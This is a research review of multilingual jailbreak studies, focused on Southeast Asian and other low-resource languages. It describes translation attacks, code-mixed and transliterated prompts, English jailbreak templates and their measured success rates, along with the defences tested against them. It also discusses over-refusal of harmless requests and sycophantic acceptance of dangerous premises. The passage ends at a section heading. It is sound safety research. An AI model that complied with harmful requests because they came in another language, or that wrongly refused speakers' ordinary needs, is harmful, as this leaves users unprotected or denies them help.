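# Jailbreaks and gaps in safety training in Southeast Asian and other low-resource languages

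## What is a safety gap between languages, and why does it matter in Southeast Asia?

A safety gap between languages is the difference between how safely a language model behaves in English and in another language. A chatbot may refuse to help with a fraud when asked in English but comply when asked in Burmese. The gap matters a great deal in Southeast Asia, which has 671 million people, 8.75% of the world's population, and some 1,300 indigenous languages, according to *SEACrowd*, a catalogue of datasets for the region (Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024). A few of those languages fill tens of millions of web pages, but most hardly appear online, and language models learn mainly from online material.

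### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages, and English dominates each of them. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token, or short piece of text, from the tokens before it. After pretraining, the model can continue a text in any language it has seen enough of, but it does not yet consistently answer questions or refuse them.

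Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Common Crawl says its data has been a primary training source for many large language models, and concedes on its blog that the data "has always been biased towards English content". About half of all websites are in English (49.5% in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*), but English's share of training text can be higher. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection with 16 trillion tokens of English (55%) and 13 trillion for nearly 200 other languages combined. English makes up 78% of the FineWeb collections, which the paper uses for comparison. Lovenia and colleagues found only eleven Southeast Asian languages in Common Crawl, with a combined share of 2.36%. Leading developers rarely publish their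 own data mixtures, so open collections like these are the best available guide.

The model then goes through instruction tuning, in which it trains on requests paired with good answers. Too few people write such pairs in languages other than English. The *Aya Dataset* (2024) was the first open, human-curated multilingual collection of them, and it took 2,997 volunteers in 119 countries eight months to produce 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Machine-translating English pairs is much cheaper but introduces errors. Editors for the Aya project checked a machine-translated test set in six languages, none of them Southeast Asian, and changed at least 41% of the prompts in each language.

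Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. As *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) summarises it, the common method is supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This requires costly human supervision, and each additional language needs its own fluent raters. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found that of 24 leading models with a technical report, 20 supported many languages, but developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages for only 5. Any caution a typical model shows in Lao or Javanese has therefore probably carried over mostly from training in English.

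### How researchers measure the gap

A jailbreak is a request whose wording gets a model to comply when its training should make it refuse. A translation attack does this by putting the request into another language. It is perhaps the simplest jailbreak, since only the language changes. Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer.

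Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful prompts in English and it gives harmful answers to 10 of them. The attack success rate is 5%. If the model gives harmful answers to 60 of the same prompts in Burmese, the rate is 30% and the safety gap is 25 percentage points. Saying that the model fails six times as often in Burmese describes the same result but sounds worse.

Few research groups have enough fluent readers to decide which of thousands of answers in ten languages are harmful, so they often use a judge model, a language model that rates another model's answers as safe or unsafe. Its mistakes carry over into the results. If the judge in the example had wrongly rated 20 garbled Burmese answers as unsafe, the true rate would be 20%, and the gap would be 15 points instead of 25.

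A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% in both languages but would be useless, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It is hard to predict which way a model will err in a language it knows badly. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless prompts too often in low-resource scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe text. Safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

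A commercial chatbot may also have a guard model, which *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes as a model that sits before or after the chat model and classifies prompts and answers as safe or harmful. It can block harmful answers that the chat model gives despite its refusal training. However, most guard models are designed primarily for English, so they may be weak in the same languages as refusal training.

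### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two national languages, one with about 29 million native speakers and the other with about 18 million. The larger has 2 million Wikipedia articles and the smaller has 5,500. Two catalogues of research data list 69 items for the larger language and 2 for the smaller.

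Joshi and colleagues sorted the world's languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how much labelled data and unlabelled text each has. Labelled data is text or speech to which people have added the answers a system should learn. For unlabelled text, the researchers counted Wikipedia pages. Class 5 contains seven languages, including English. Class 0 contains 2,191 languages, 88% of the total. Vietnamese is in class 4, Indonesian in class 3 and Lao in class 2.

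The classes are convenient and many later studies use them, but they are rough. Cebuano, a major language of the Philippines, shares class 3 with Indonesian, probably because it has an unusually large Wikipedia. But *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) lists about 139,000 web documents in Cebuano and 98 million in Indonesian. The table below shows document counts from that paper's collection, HPLT v2, and from *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text in languages other than English. For comparison, HPLT v2 has 4.39 billion documents in English.

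| Language | Usual script | Documents in HPLT v2 | English documents for each one | Documents in *FineWeb2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Latin | 100.7 million | 44 | 61.1 million |
| Indonesian | Latin | 98.1 million | 45 | 100.2 million |
| Malay | Latin | 18.4 million | 240 | 9.4 million |
| Thai | Thai | 17.7 million | 250 | 35.9 million |
| Tamil | Tamil | 6.1 million | 720 | 5.5 million |
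| Tagalog (Filipino) | Latin | 1.9 million | 2,300 | 2.3 million |
| Burmese | Burmese | 1.4 million | 3,200 | 1.6 million |
| Khmer | Khmer | 0.7 million | 6,300 | 1.6 million |
| Javanese | Latin | 196,000 | 22,000 | outside the 80 largest |
| Lao | Lao | 29,500 | 150,000 | outside the 80 largest |

The two collections differ by a factor of about two for Malay, Thai and Khmer, so small differences in rank mean little, but the large differences are reliable. Vietnamese and Indonesian are poor in data only compared with English and a handful of other languages. Malay and Thai have noticeably less data, followed by Tamil and then Tagalog. Burmese, Khmer, Javanese and Lao are low-resource by any reasonable standard.

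Javanese is the clearest example of how a language can have many speakers but relatively little text online. It has tens of millions of speakers, yet Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000, has over fourteen times as many documents in HPLT v2. The number of speakers does matter somewhat. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) found that datasets and language technology cluster around languages that have both many speakers and an institutional role. But people on Java do much of their public writing in Indonesian, the national language, so web crawls, which collect public writing, pick up less Javanese.

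The line between high- and low-resource languages is partly a matter of judgment. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, treats 20 languages other than English as high-resource, including Indonesian and Vietnamese. Thai is not on the list, although it makes up 0.79% of the documents in the model's non-English web data, only slightly less than Vietnamese at 0.89%. The *Aya Dataset* puts Indonesian and Malay in a middle group and calls its own grouping "inevitably imperfect". *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) offers a finer scale that matches eleven dimensions to five levels, from very low to very high. Safety studies mostly use simpler labels, and two studies may well mean different things by "low-resource".

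The source of the training text matters as well as the amount. Half of the Malay documents in HPLT v2 come from blogging platforms. Wikipedia supplies 74% of the documents in Waray and 66% in Iloko, two smaller languages of the Philippines. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. When the training text in a language is mostly scripture and encyclopedia entries, it includes few examples of how speakers write about drugs, debts or suicide, which a model needs to answer safely on those subjects.

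This matters because models are generally less safe in languages with less data. A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), reports that vulnerabilities increase markedly in low-resource languages.

### Two people whom a gap concerns

One kind of user switches languages to get harmful help. This person doesn't need to speak Lao or Burmese, because software can translate both the request and the answer. The victims may live anywhere. So even a company with hardly any customers in Laos has a reason to care how its model behaves in Lao.

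Someone trying to jailbreak a model will look for the language in which its safeguards are weakest, so an average over many languages is a poor measure of the risk. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with older test results for Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023. Its harmlessness score averaged 69 out of 100 across ten languages, but it was 94 in English and 18.4 in Bengali.

The other person is an ordinary speaker who writes in Khmer or Tagalog because they think in that language, not because they want to get around the model's safeguards. They get whatever protection the model offers in their language, and when it fails, the harm tends to fall on them or on people near them. Over-refusal also affects them, because a model that refuses a harmless question about medicine in Burmese withholds help that an English speaker would have got.

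Tests built around refusal capture this second person's situation badly. A parent might write in Tagalog that their child's fever has gone, so they will stop the prescribed antibiotics early, and then ask what to cook for dinner. The model has no reason to refuse, but it would be unsafe to go along with the mistaken belief instead of correcting it before turning to dinner. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for scoring safety as a choice between refusing and answering, which misses cases where a model tacitly accepts a user's dangerous premise. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) argue in the published version of *SEA-SafeguardBench* that tests translated from English also overlook dangers particular to the region, such as misinformation that only makes sense in its local context.

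The distinction between people who switch languages to get around safeguards and ordinary speakers affects how to read almost any figure on safety gaps. Most attack success rates come from English prompts that openly ask for something harmful, so they mainly measure the risk from people who switch languages. A broken, half-intelligible answer is little use to them, even if a judge model marks it as harmful. A fluent answer with one wrong assumption can do real damage to an ordinary speaker, and refusal tests will not detect it. An attacker may find a gap in Lao as useful as one in Indonesian, but a gap in Indonesian exposes far more ordinary users.

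### Models made for the region

Besides chatbots from American and Chinese laboratories, Southeast Asian speakers can use regionally adapted models, which are general models trained further on the region's languages. SEA-LION, SeaLLMs and Sailor cover several Southeast Asian languages, while others focus on one country, such as Typhoon and WangchanX for Thai. Regional models can write more naturally in these languages. When Lovenia and colleagues compared the naturalness of 18 models' writing, they rated 58.57% of SEA-LION's texts as natural, against 16.67% for GPT-4, then a leading commercial model. A more fluent model is not necessarily safer, though. The original model may already have learned, mostly in English, which requests to refuse. Further training could strengthen those refusals in Thai or Burmese by improving the model's understanding of requests, or it could weaken them.

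The question is whether people who write in Southeast Asian languages get the same protection from these models as people who write in English and, where they do not, whether regional adaptation, filters or better training can close the gap.

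## Do models comply more often when a harmful request is translated?

In most experiments since 2023, models complied more often when a harmful request was translated. The increase ranges from almost nothing to about 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the language. The best-known compliance rate, 79%, is higher than the rate for any single language because it counts a request as successful if any of four attempts in different languages worked.

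### GPT-4 and the 79% figure

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, ran the experiment that people still cite most often. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages and sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They then translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand. They counted an answer as a success for the attacker if GPT-4 engaged with the request, as a failure if GPT-4 refused, and as "unclear" if the answer was nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

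The researchers divided the languages into three groups of four by the amount of data available. In English, GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests.

| Group | GPT-4 complied, by language | Average of the four | Complied in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53.1%, Scots Gaelic 43.1%, Hmong 28.9%, Guarani 16.0% | 35.2% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | Bengali 13.3%, Thai 10.4%, Hebrew 7.1%, Ukrainian 2.3% | 8.3% | 21.9% |
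| High-resource | Hindi 6.5%, Arabic 3.7%, Chinese 2.7%, Italian 0.6% | 3.4% | 11.0% |

The last column shows what the paper calls a combined attack, in which an attacker tries every request in all four languages of a group and succeeds if any of the four answers is harmful. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the four low-resource rates would combine to 1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84), or 84%. The measured 79% is a little lower, presumably because some requests are hard to get answered in any language.

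A combined rate is a fair measure of the risk from someone who has free translation software and is willing to try several languages. But English had only one attempt, so "from under 1% to 79%" compares one try with the best of four. A single request in one low-resource language got a harmful answer 35% of the time on average, and 53% of the time in the worst case. Both *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) omit this qualification and give 79% as the success rate of translating into low-resource languages.

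Two of the twelve languages are Southeast Asian. In Thai, GPT-4 complied with 54 of the 520 requests (about 10%), compared with 5 in English. The Thai rate is still far below 79%. On requests about child sexual abuse material, however, Thai alone raised the mid-resource group's combined rate to that of the low-resource group.

GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of requests in Hmong, a language spoken in the highlands of Laos, Vietnam, Thailand and southern China. This was the lowest refusal rate of any language tested, but two thirds of its answers were unclear. Often it just named the language or translated the request into English. When it did give a clear answer, it complied 86% of the time. The success rate in Hmong was therefore held down almost entirely by unclear answers rather than refusals. A model that understood Hmong better might refuse the requests that got unclear answers or comply with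 them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The harmful answers were also worse than those an attacker could get in English. A well-known English role-play jailbreak worked on 56% of the requests, about as often as translating them into Zulu alone, but Yong and colleagues noticed that its answers were more detailed and used more technical vocabulary. GPT-4 sometimes misread requests in the low-resource languages, for instance by mistaking a computer script for the script of a play.

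### MultiJail and the difference between accident and attack

A second study from the same month is more useful for Southeast Asia, because three of its nine non-English languages come from the region. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test set called MultiJail. It has 315 harmful English prompts, mostly from a collection by the AI company Anthropic, each translated by native speakers.

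The researchers tested the prompts in two scenarios, which they called unintentional and intentional. The unintentional scenario represents an ordinary speaker of the language, so they sent the translated prompt by itself. The intentional scenario represents an attacker, so they added an English jailbreak copied from a jailbreak-sharing website. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

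| Model and scenario | English | Vietnamese | Thai | Javanese | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompt alone | 0.6% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, prompt alone | 1.0% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| ChatGPT, with English jailbreak | 72.1% | 81.3% | 81.9% | 71.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4, with English jailbreak | 28.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 52.4% | 40.7% |

Without a jailbreak, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave unsafe answers more often in all three regional languages than in English. With the jailbreak, language made much less difference for ChatGPT, which already gave unsafe answers to most English prompts and was slightly safer in Javanese. For GPT-4, the jailbreak raised the unsafe rate in English, and using Thai or Javanese raised it further.

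Deng and colleagues conclude that harmful answers are about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. GPT-4's rates in individual languages fit this conclusion, but ChatGPT's ratio depends heavily on Bengali, where 28.3% of answers were harmful. Its rates in the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, were 7.9% and 8.6%, less than half the rate in Thai. They were close to the rate in Vietnamese, which the study counts as high-resource, so the amount of data clearly doesn't explain all the variation. Some of it may also come from the test, since Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, trace outliers in MultiJail to severe mistranslations.

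The label "unintentional" doesn't fit the first scenario well, because most of the prompts come from red-teaming, in which people set out to make a model misbehave. The scenario is closest to ordinary use on subjects such as self-harm. The paper's opening example is a question about how to self-injure without others noticing, which a person in distress might well ask in their own language. ChatGPT handled it safely in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

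The study also measured how often a prompt got an unsafe answer in at least one of the languages. With the prompt alone, this rate was 44.8% for ChatGPT and 27.3% for GPT-4. With the English jailbreak, GPT-4's rate was 79.05%. The closeness to the AdvBench figure is a coincidence, since this experiment used different prompts and languages and added a jailbreak.

In a smaller experiment, Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with Google Translate's, and ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.2%. An attacker can therefore do just as well with free software. In another, they translated the English jailbreak along with the prompt, which cut the unsafe rate from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the biggest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT did not understand the translated instructions well enough to follow them. If so, a model's poor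 command of a language can weaken its refusals but also protect it from complicated attacks.

Only a preliminary test covered more of the region's languages. It used 15 especially difficult prompts, machine-translated into 30 languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses about 11% of the time in high-resource languages and 55% of the time in low-resource ones. The low-resource group included Burmese, Tamil and Javanese, while Indonesian and Thai were in the medium-resource group. Fifteen prompts are too few to say much about any one language.

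A third study from October 2023 found gaps even in languages with plenty of speakers and text. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages, none of them Southeast Asian. The prompts cover 14 safety issues, from insults and mental health to attempts to hijack a model's instructions. ChatGPT's answers were unsafe 1.0% of the time in English and 15.9% on average in the other nine languages. Even in German, the rate was 14.7%. These rates are hard to compare with those from the other two studies because XSafety defines "unsafe" much more broadly and its judge model agreed with human graders in only 88.5% of cases.

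### Ten models in 79 languages

The broadest recent test, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026), covers ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It is designed to separate harm that translation causes from harm that was already there, because a model that answers a dangerous question in English will probably answer it in Khmer too.

The study therefore looks only at prompts that got a safe answer in English, and asks how many of them got an unsafe answer in language L:

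bypass rate in L = (prompts answered safely in English but unsafely in L) ÷ (prompts answered safely in English)

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful prompts in English, and it answers 160 safely and 40 unsafely. In Khmer, it gives unsafe answers to 48 of the 160 and 36 of the 40. The bypass rate is 48 ÷ 160, or 30%. The ordinary attack success rate is 20% in English and 84 ÷ 200, or 42%, in Khmer, so the safety gap is 22 percentage points. The two measures differ partly because the bypass rate leaves out the four prompts that got unsafe answers in English but safe ones in Khmer.

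By this measure, the ten models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Even the best model gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the translated prompts it had handled safely in English, which is a high rate for widely used models three years after the first warnings.

However, a bypass rate cannot fall below zero, and inconsistency alone can raise it. A model that gave harmful answers to one prompt in five at random, in every language, would have a bypass rate of 20% but no safety gap. The range of 21.9% to 44.4% is therefore not a range of safety gaps and is not directly comparable with the percentages from 2023.

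Migone points out that the risk is concentrated in certain language families, broadly the same ones across the ten models. But these also tend to be the languages in which machine translation produces garbled text, so the ordering may partly reflect the quality of the translations. The finding that does hold under every statistical control in the study is that different models are weak in different families.

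The other problem is that the models' ranking depends on how the study conditions on safe behaviour in English. The study tried three reasonable methods that all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed places depending on the method, even though each method used the same answers. Rankings built from numbers like these are therefore not a reliable way for a buyer to find the safest model in Lao or Burmese.

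Migone also works for a company that gains if customers believe the safety gap between languages is large. Welo Data (2026) introduced Migone as one of its vice presidents when it announced a conference talk on the research. The company sells multilingual training data, and its sales page, *Multilingual AI Infrastructure*, advertises the finding that unsafe answers are four to five times as common in low-resource languages as in English. To Migone's credit, the paper reports the two problems that most weaken that sales pitch.

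The study offers only limited evidence about Southeast Asia. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which describes an earlier version with about 210,000 machine-graded answers, reports relatively small gaps for Austronesian languages and the largest gaps for two African families, Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan. The Austronesian result is mildly encouraging for island Southeast Asia, since the family includes Malay, Tagalog, Javanese and Cebuano. It doesn't cover the mainland languages Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Thai and Vietnamese, which belong to other families. Austronesian languages are also spoken from Madagascar to Hawaii, and an average across the family could hide a bad result in any one language.

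### Do known jailbreaks and defences work in every language?

Attackers can combine translation with other methods, as the deliberate scenario in MultiJail did. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested such combinations more systematically, with six models and ten languages. None of the languages is Southeast Asian, but Bengali, Telugu and Swahili are at the low-resource end. The study used AdvBench and 200 prompts from the more varied HarmBench, first as plain requests and then with two published jailbreaks. One restates the request in formal logic, and the other surrounds it with instructions that its inventors had tuned against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

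With plain requests from HarmBench, the rate of unsafe answers varied much more by language in the four open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, than in the commercial ones. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4% of the prompts in English and to no more than 8% in any language. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed between 1.5% and 6%, and English was one of its two worst languages. The smaller Llama model went from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali, and the larger went from 13.5% in English to 49.5% in Telugu.

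The jailbreaks often reversed this order. Averaged over the models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for the logic jailbreak. For the smaller Qwen model, the logic jailbreak raised the unsafe rate in English from 11.5% to 80% but lowered it in Telugu from 47.5% to 19%. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual prompts in languages they handle well, and so are easier to trick in them. This fits the earlier result that ChatGPT became safer when the jailbreak was in a low-resource language. However, the Telugu figure may make the model look safer than it is, because the study leaves invalid answers out of its unsafe rates, and a model that misinterprets a prompt produces more of those.

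There were important exceptions. The second jailbreak never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English with the HarmBench prompts, but it succeeded with 44% of them in Turkish, 45% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. Its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 15% in English to 82% in Bengali. So developers can make a model resistant to a known attack in English but leave it vulnerable to the same attack in other languages, even one with as much data as Chinese. Testing only plain requests would have missed this, because both models looked about equally safe in every language without a jailbreak.

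The defences were just as uneven. In one, the model checked its own answer for harm. Against the second jailbreak, this reduced GPT-4o's unsafe rate from 15% to about 0.5% in English. In Bengali the rate fell from 82% but was still about 25%. Self-checking generally helped stronger models more. On plain English requests, the smaller Qwen model's unsafe rate rose from 11.5% to about 27.5%, perhaps because the model follows instructions less well. Languages that were less safe before the check were usually still less safe after it.

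The other defence was a small guard model that checks answers. The researchers trained it on one model's answers to plain requests, and it still detected most of the harmful answers to jailbreaks across all six models. It did worse on other models' answers to plain requests. The best versions caught about nine in ten of the harmful answers there, but nearly half of the answers they flagged were harmless.

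### How the 2023 figures compare with newer models

Two of the studies used the same 520 AdvBench prompts, so they offer the cleanest comparison over time. In 2023, GPT-4 complied with 13.3% of the prompts in Bengali, 3.7% in Arabic and 2.7% in Chinese. In the tests by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 0.8% in Bengali, 0.2% in Arabic and 0.2% in Chinese. People graded the answers in the first study and a judge model graded them in the second, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of this size. Developers may also have trained on AdvBench since then, as it is public and well known, so the improvement may be smaller on new prompts.

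Newer commercial models have also resisted plain translation in some languages where GPT-4 was weakest. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent MultiJail prompts in Zulu, Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans to seven models from five companies, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2 and Claude 3.5. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). English was still the safest language for every model, but with just 47 prompts the differences in harmful answers were not statistically significant.

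Marx and Dunaiski present this as a dramatic fall from the 83.49% that MultiJail recorded for Swahili in 2023. But that figure comes from the deliberate scenario, where the English jailbreak accounted for most of the rate. The translated prompt alone had a rate of 7.9% in 2023. Compared with that, there was hardly any fall, so the evidence for progress comes mainly from the Zulu result and AdvBench.

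These rates are lower than the bypass rates of 22% to 44% in Migone's study of 79 languages, but the two studies used different languages, models and measures. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the prompts that survived translation best, in four languages, while Migone included many languages that machine translation handles badly. Garbled prompts can make both the model's answer and the grading of it less reliable. Most likely, plain translation has become a weak attack on leading commercial models in languages they handle fairly well, but remains a stronger one in languages with very little data and on many open models.

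Other recent work also suggests that a gap remains. *Minionese*, an 18-language benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, found that prompts which models reliably refuse in English can succeed when translated. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges that safety training can degrade in lower-resource languages. But models do not always fail more often in these languages. Zhang and colleagues found more failures in English than in low-resource languages in 22 of the 61 configurations they tested, and in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) a Llama model failed most often in English.

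The 79% figure comes from a June 2023 model and an attacker with four attempts, so it is a poor guide to how a current chatbot responds to one request in Thai or Vietnamese. Even in 2023, the rates for plain requests in those two languages were only 5% to 18%. Good multilingual training can probably reduce the gap for plain requests in Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian to a few percentage points, as it did for GPT-4o in Bengali. There is much less reason to expect this for Burmese, Khmer or Lao, which have far less text to learn from, or for open models that nobody has trained to refuse in those languages.

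## What happens when languages are mixed or written in another script?

When a harmful request mixes languages or uses an unusual script, models usually refuse it less often than the same request in plain English. There is much less evidence that mixing languages or changing the script weakens safeguards more than full translation does. Some of the most striking results depend on how a study counts answers from a model that didn't understand the question.

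### How people write and what the model receives

Everyday messages in Southeast Asia often look very different from translated test prompts. Many Singaporeans write Singlish, a creole-like variety of English, and many Filipinos mix Tagalog and English in Taglish. Malaysians put English words into Malay sentences. Tamil speakers often type in Latin letters, and Vietnamese speakers sometimes leave out diacritics, the marks that show tones and distinguish vowels. The table gives illustrative versions of one harmless question, "What time does the clinic open tomorrow?"

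| Way of writing | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Singlish | Tomorrow clinic open what time ah? | The words are English, but the grammar isn't standard |
| Taglish | Anong oras mag-o-open ang clinic bukas? | "Open" takes a Tagalog verb form |
| Malay-English | Esok clinic open pukul berapa? | English words replace some Malay ones |
| Tamil in Latin letters, with English | Naalaikku clinic ethana manikku open aagum? | The Tamil words have no fixed spelling |
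| Vietnamese without diacritics | Ngay mai phong kham mo cua luc may gio? | Different words now look the same |

Before a model processes these sentences, a program called a tokeniser cuts them into tokens from a fixed list, which developers build from character sequences that are common in training text. A common English word is usually one token, while an unusual string such as "mag-o-open" usually breaks into several. The split varies by model.

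A change of script replaces every token in a word. The Tamil word for "tomorrow", நாளை, takes up 12 bytes, three for each of its four characters. The Latin spelling "naalai" takes up six, none of which match the original. A model can learn that the two spellings are the same word only from training text that uses both in similar ways. Missing diacritics can make a word ambiguous. The Vietnamese "mo" in the table stands for *mở* (open), but it could also be *mổ* (operate on) or *mộ* (grave), and the model has to infer which from the context.

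Unreadable characters are probably not the problem. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 prompts in South Asian languages through two multilingual tokenisers, and neither produced an "unknown" token. But the chat models in the study don't use these tokenisers, and a model can have tokens for a word without having learned what it means.

### Mixing up to ten languages in one prompt

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) is the best-known early test of mixed-language prompts. It used GPT-4o to combine the English version of each MultiJail prompt and its nine translations into a single prompt. The resulting prompts contained almost eight languages on average, and about a fifth of their tokens were English.

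The study tested ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Across the six models in its main comparison, the average attack success rate was 14% in English, 26% in a plain Javanese translation and 30% with the mixed prompts. The mixed prompts therefore worked about twice as often as the English ones, but only slightly more often than the Javanese ones. The paper's headline claim of 46.7% more successful attacks than in English doesn't match these results. It seems to be a mistake, because the English rate is 46.7% *of* the mixed rate.

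Better comprehension may explain some of the difference between Javanese and mixed prompts. On average, models gave a relevant answer to 63% of the Javanese prompts and 74% of the mixed ones, according to the judge. A model that understands more prompts has more opportunities to give a harmful answer. But the share of answers containing a refusal also fell, from 62% to 54%, so comprehension is probably not the whole explanation.

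Claude 3 Sonnet was an exception, giving harmful answers to 3% of the mixed prompts, compared with 9% in Javanese and 13% in Korean. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model on the original English prompts, most of which came from the company.

In another experiment, with GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model, the researchers tried every combination of two, four, six, eight or ten languages. The attack success rate rose with the number of languages. With six languages, it also rose as more of them were low-resource. Attacks that mixed just two languages succeeded more often than attacks in one, which is the result most relevant to ordinary bilingual writing. But only nine of the 45 possible pairs include English, and only three of those nine pair it with a Southeast Asian language. The rise with larger numbers of languages is better evidence about attackers than about ordinary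 users, who don't write in eight languages at once.

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) used more natural mixtures. Its prompts combined English with one of ten other languages, none of them Southeast Asian. The other language supplied the grammar and about 60% of the text. On prompts about widely recognised harms, the rate of harmful answers rose from 9% to 68% for a small Phi model, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 and from 18% to 72% for Mistral. Replacing isolated English words with translations had less effect than natural mixing.

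These increases are much larger than those Yoo and colleagues found. But they are measured against English prompts, so they don't show how much of the increase a full translation would have caused. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for developers, warns that mixed prompts can get past safeguards trained on English, and cites Yoo and colleagues as evidence. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that mixing is worse than translation.

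### Four kinds of change in *Minionese*

*Minionese* makes that comparison directly by changing each of 385 harmful AdvBench prompts in four ways across 18 languages. It sorts the languages into four tiers by the amount of training data. Indonesian is in tier 3 with Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, and Javanese is in tier 4 with Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Guaraní. The researchers tested three small open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse, and found a different pattern for each kind of change.

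| Change to the prompt | Pattern in the attack success rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | Rises as training data gets scarcer | Llama: about 8% in tier 1, over 70% in tiers 3 and 4 |
| Repeated translation through English | Similar, but higher in several mid-resource languages | Korean on Aya: 51%, against 14% for one translation |
| Code-mixing, with most of the prompt in English | Varies less between tiers | Yoruba: 82% on Llama, 62% on Aya |
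| Transliteration | Very high for some languages with their own script, near zero for several in Latin script | Hindi on Llama: 99%; French on Aya and Qwen: 0% |

On this evidence, whether mixing languages works better than full translation depends on the model. For Llama, full translation worked better in both Yoruba (100% against 82%) and Zulu (97% against 85%). For Aya, full translation averaged about 35% in tier 4, while mixing reached 62% in both languages. Based on an analysis of the models' internal representations, the paper suggests that mixing disrupts how a model identifies the language, but it doesn't test this directly.

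The transliteration figures are harder to trust. *Minionese* counts any answer as a successful attack unless the judge model classifies it as a refusal. It first removes incoherent answers, but only by checking their language, characters and length. A fluent reply saying that the model doesn't understand the question could therefore count as a successful attack, and romanised Hindi or Korean might well produce such replies. Some of the low figures are also inconsistent. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic both have a success rate of 0% on Qwen after transliteration, yet the paper puts them 38 and 44 points below the same English baseline.

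The benchmark's other main finding is a sharp drop in safety between tiers 2 and 3. The share of cases in which models mostly refused fell from 75% to 31% for Llama and Aya, and from 88% to 50% for Qwen. These percentages almost certainly count combinations of a language and a kind of change, rather than prompts. Each of the two tiers has four languages and four kinds of change, making 16 combinations, and every figure matches a whole number out of 16, such as Llama's drop from 12 combinations to 5.

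Four languages on each side are too few to establish a general threshold. Swahili accounts for a quarter of tier 3, and it was unusually unsafe on all three models. Indonesian has far more text online than Swahili, so their shared tier is weak evidence that Indonesian prompts are as risky as Swahili ones.

### Tamil, Latin letters and fixed answer formats

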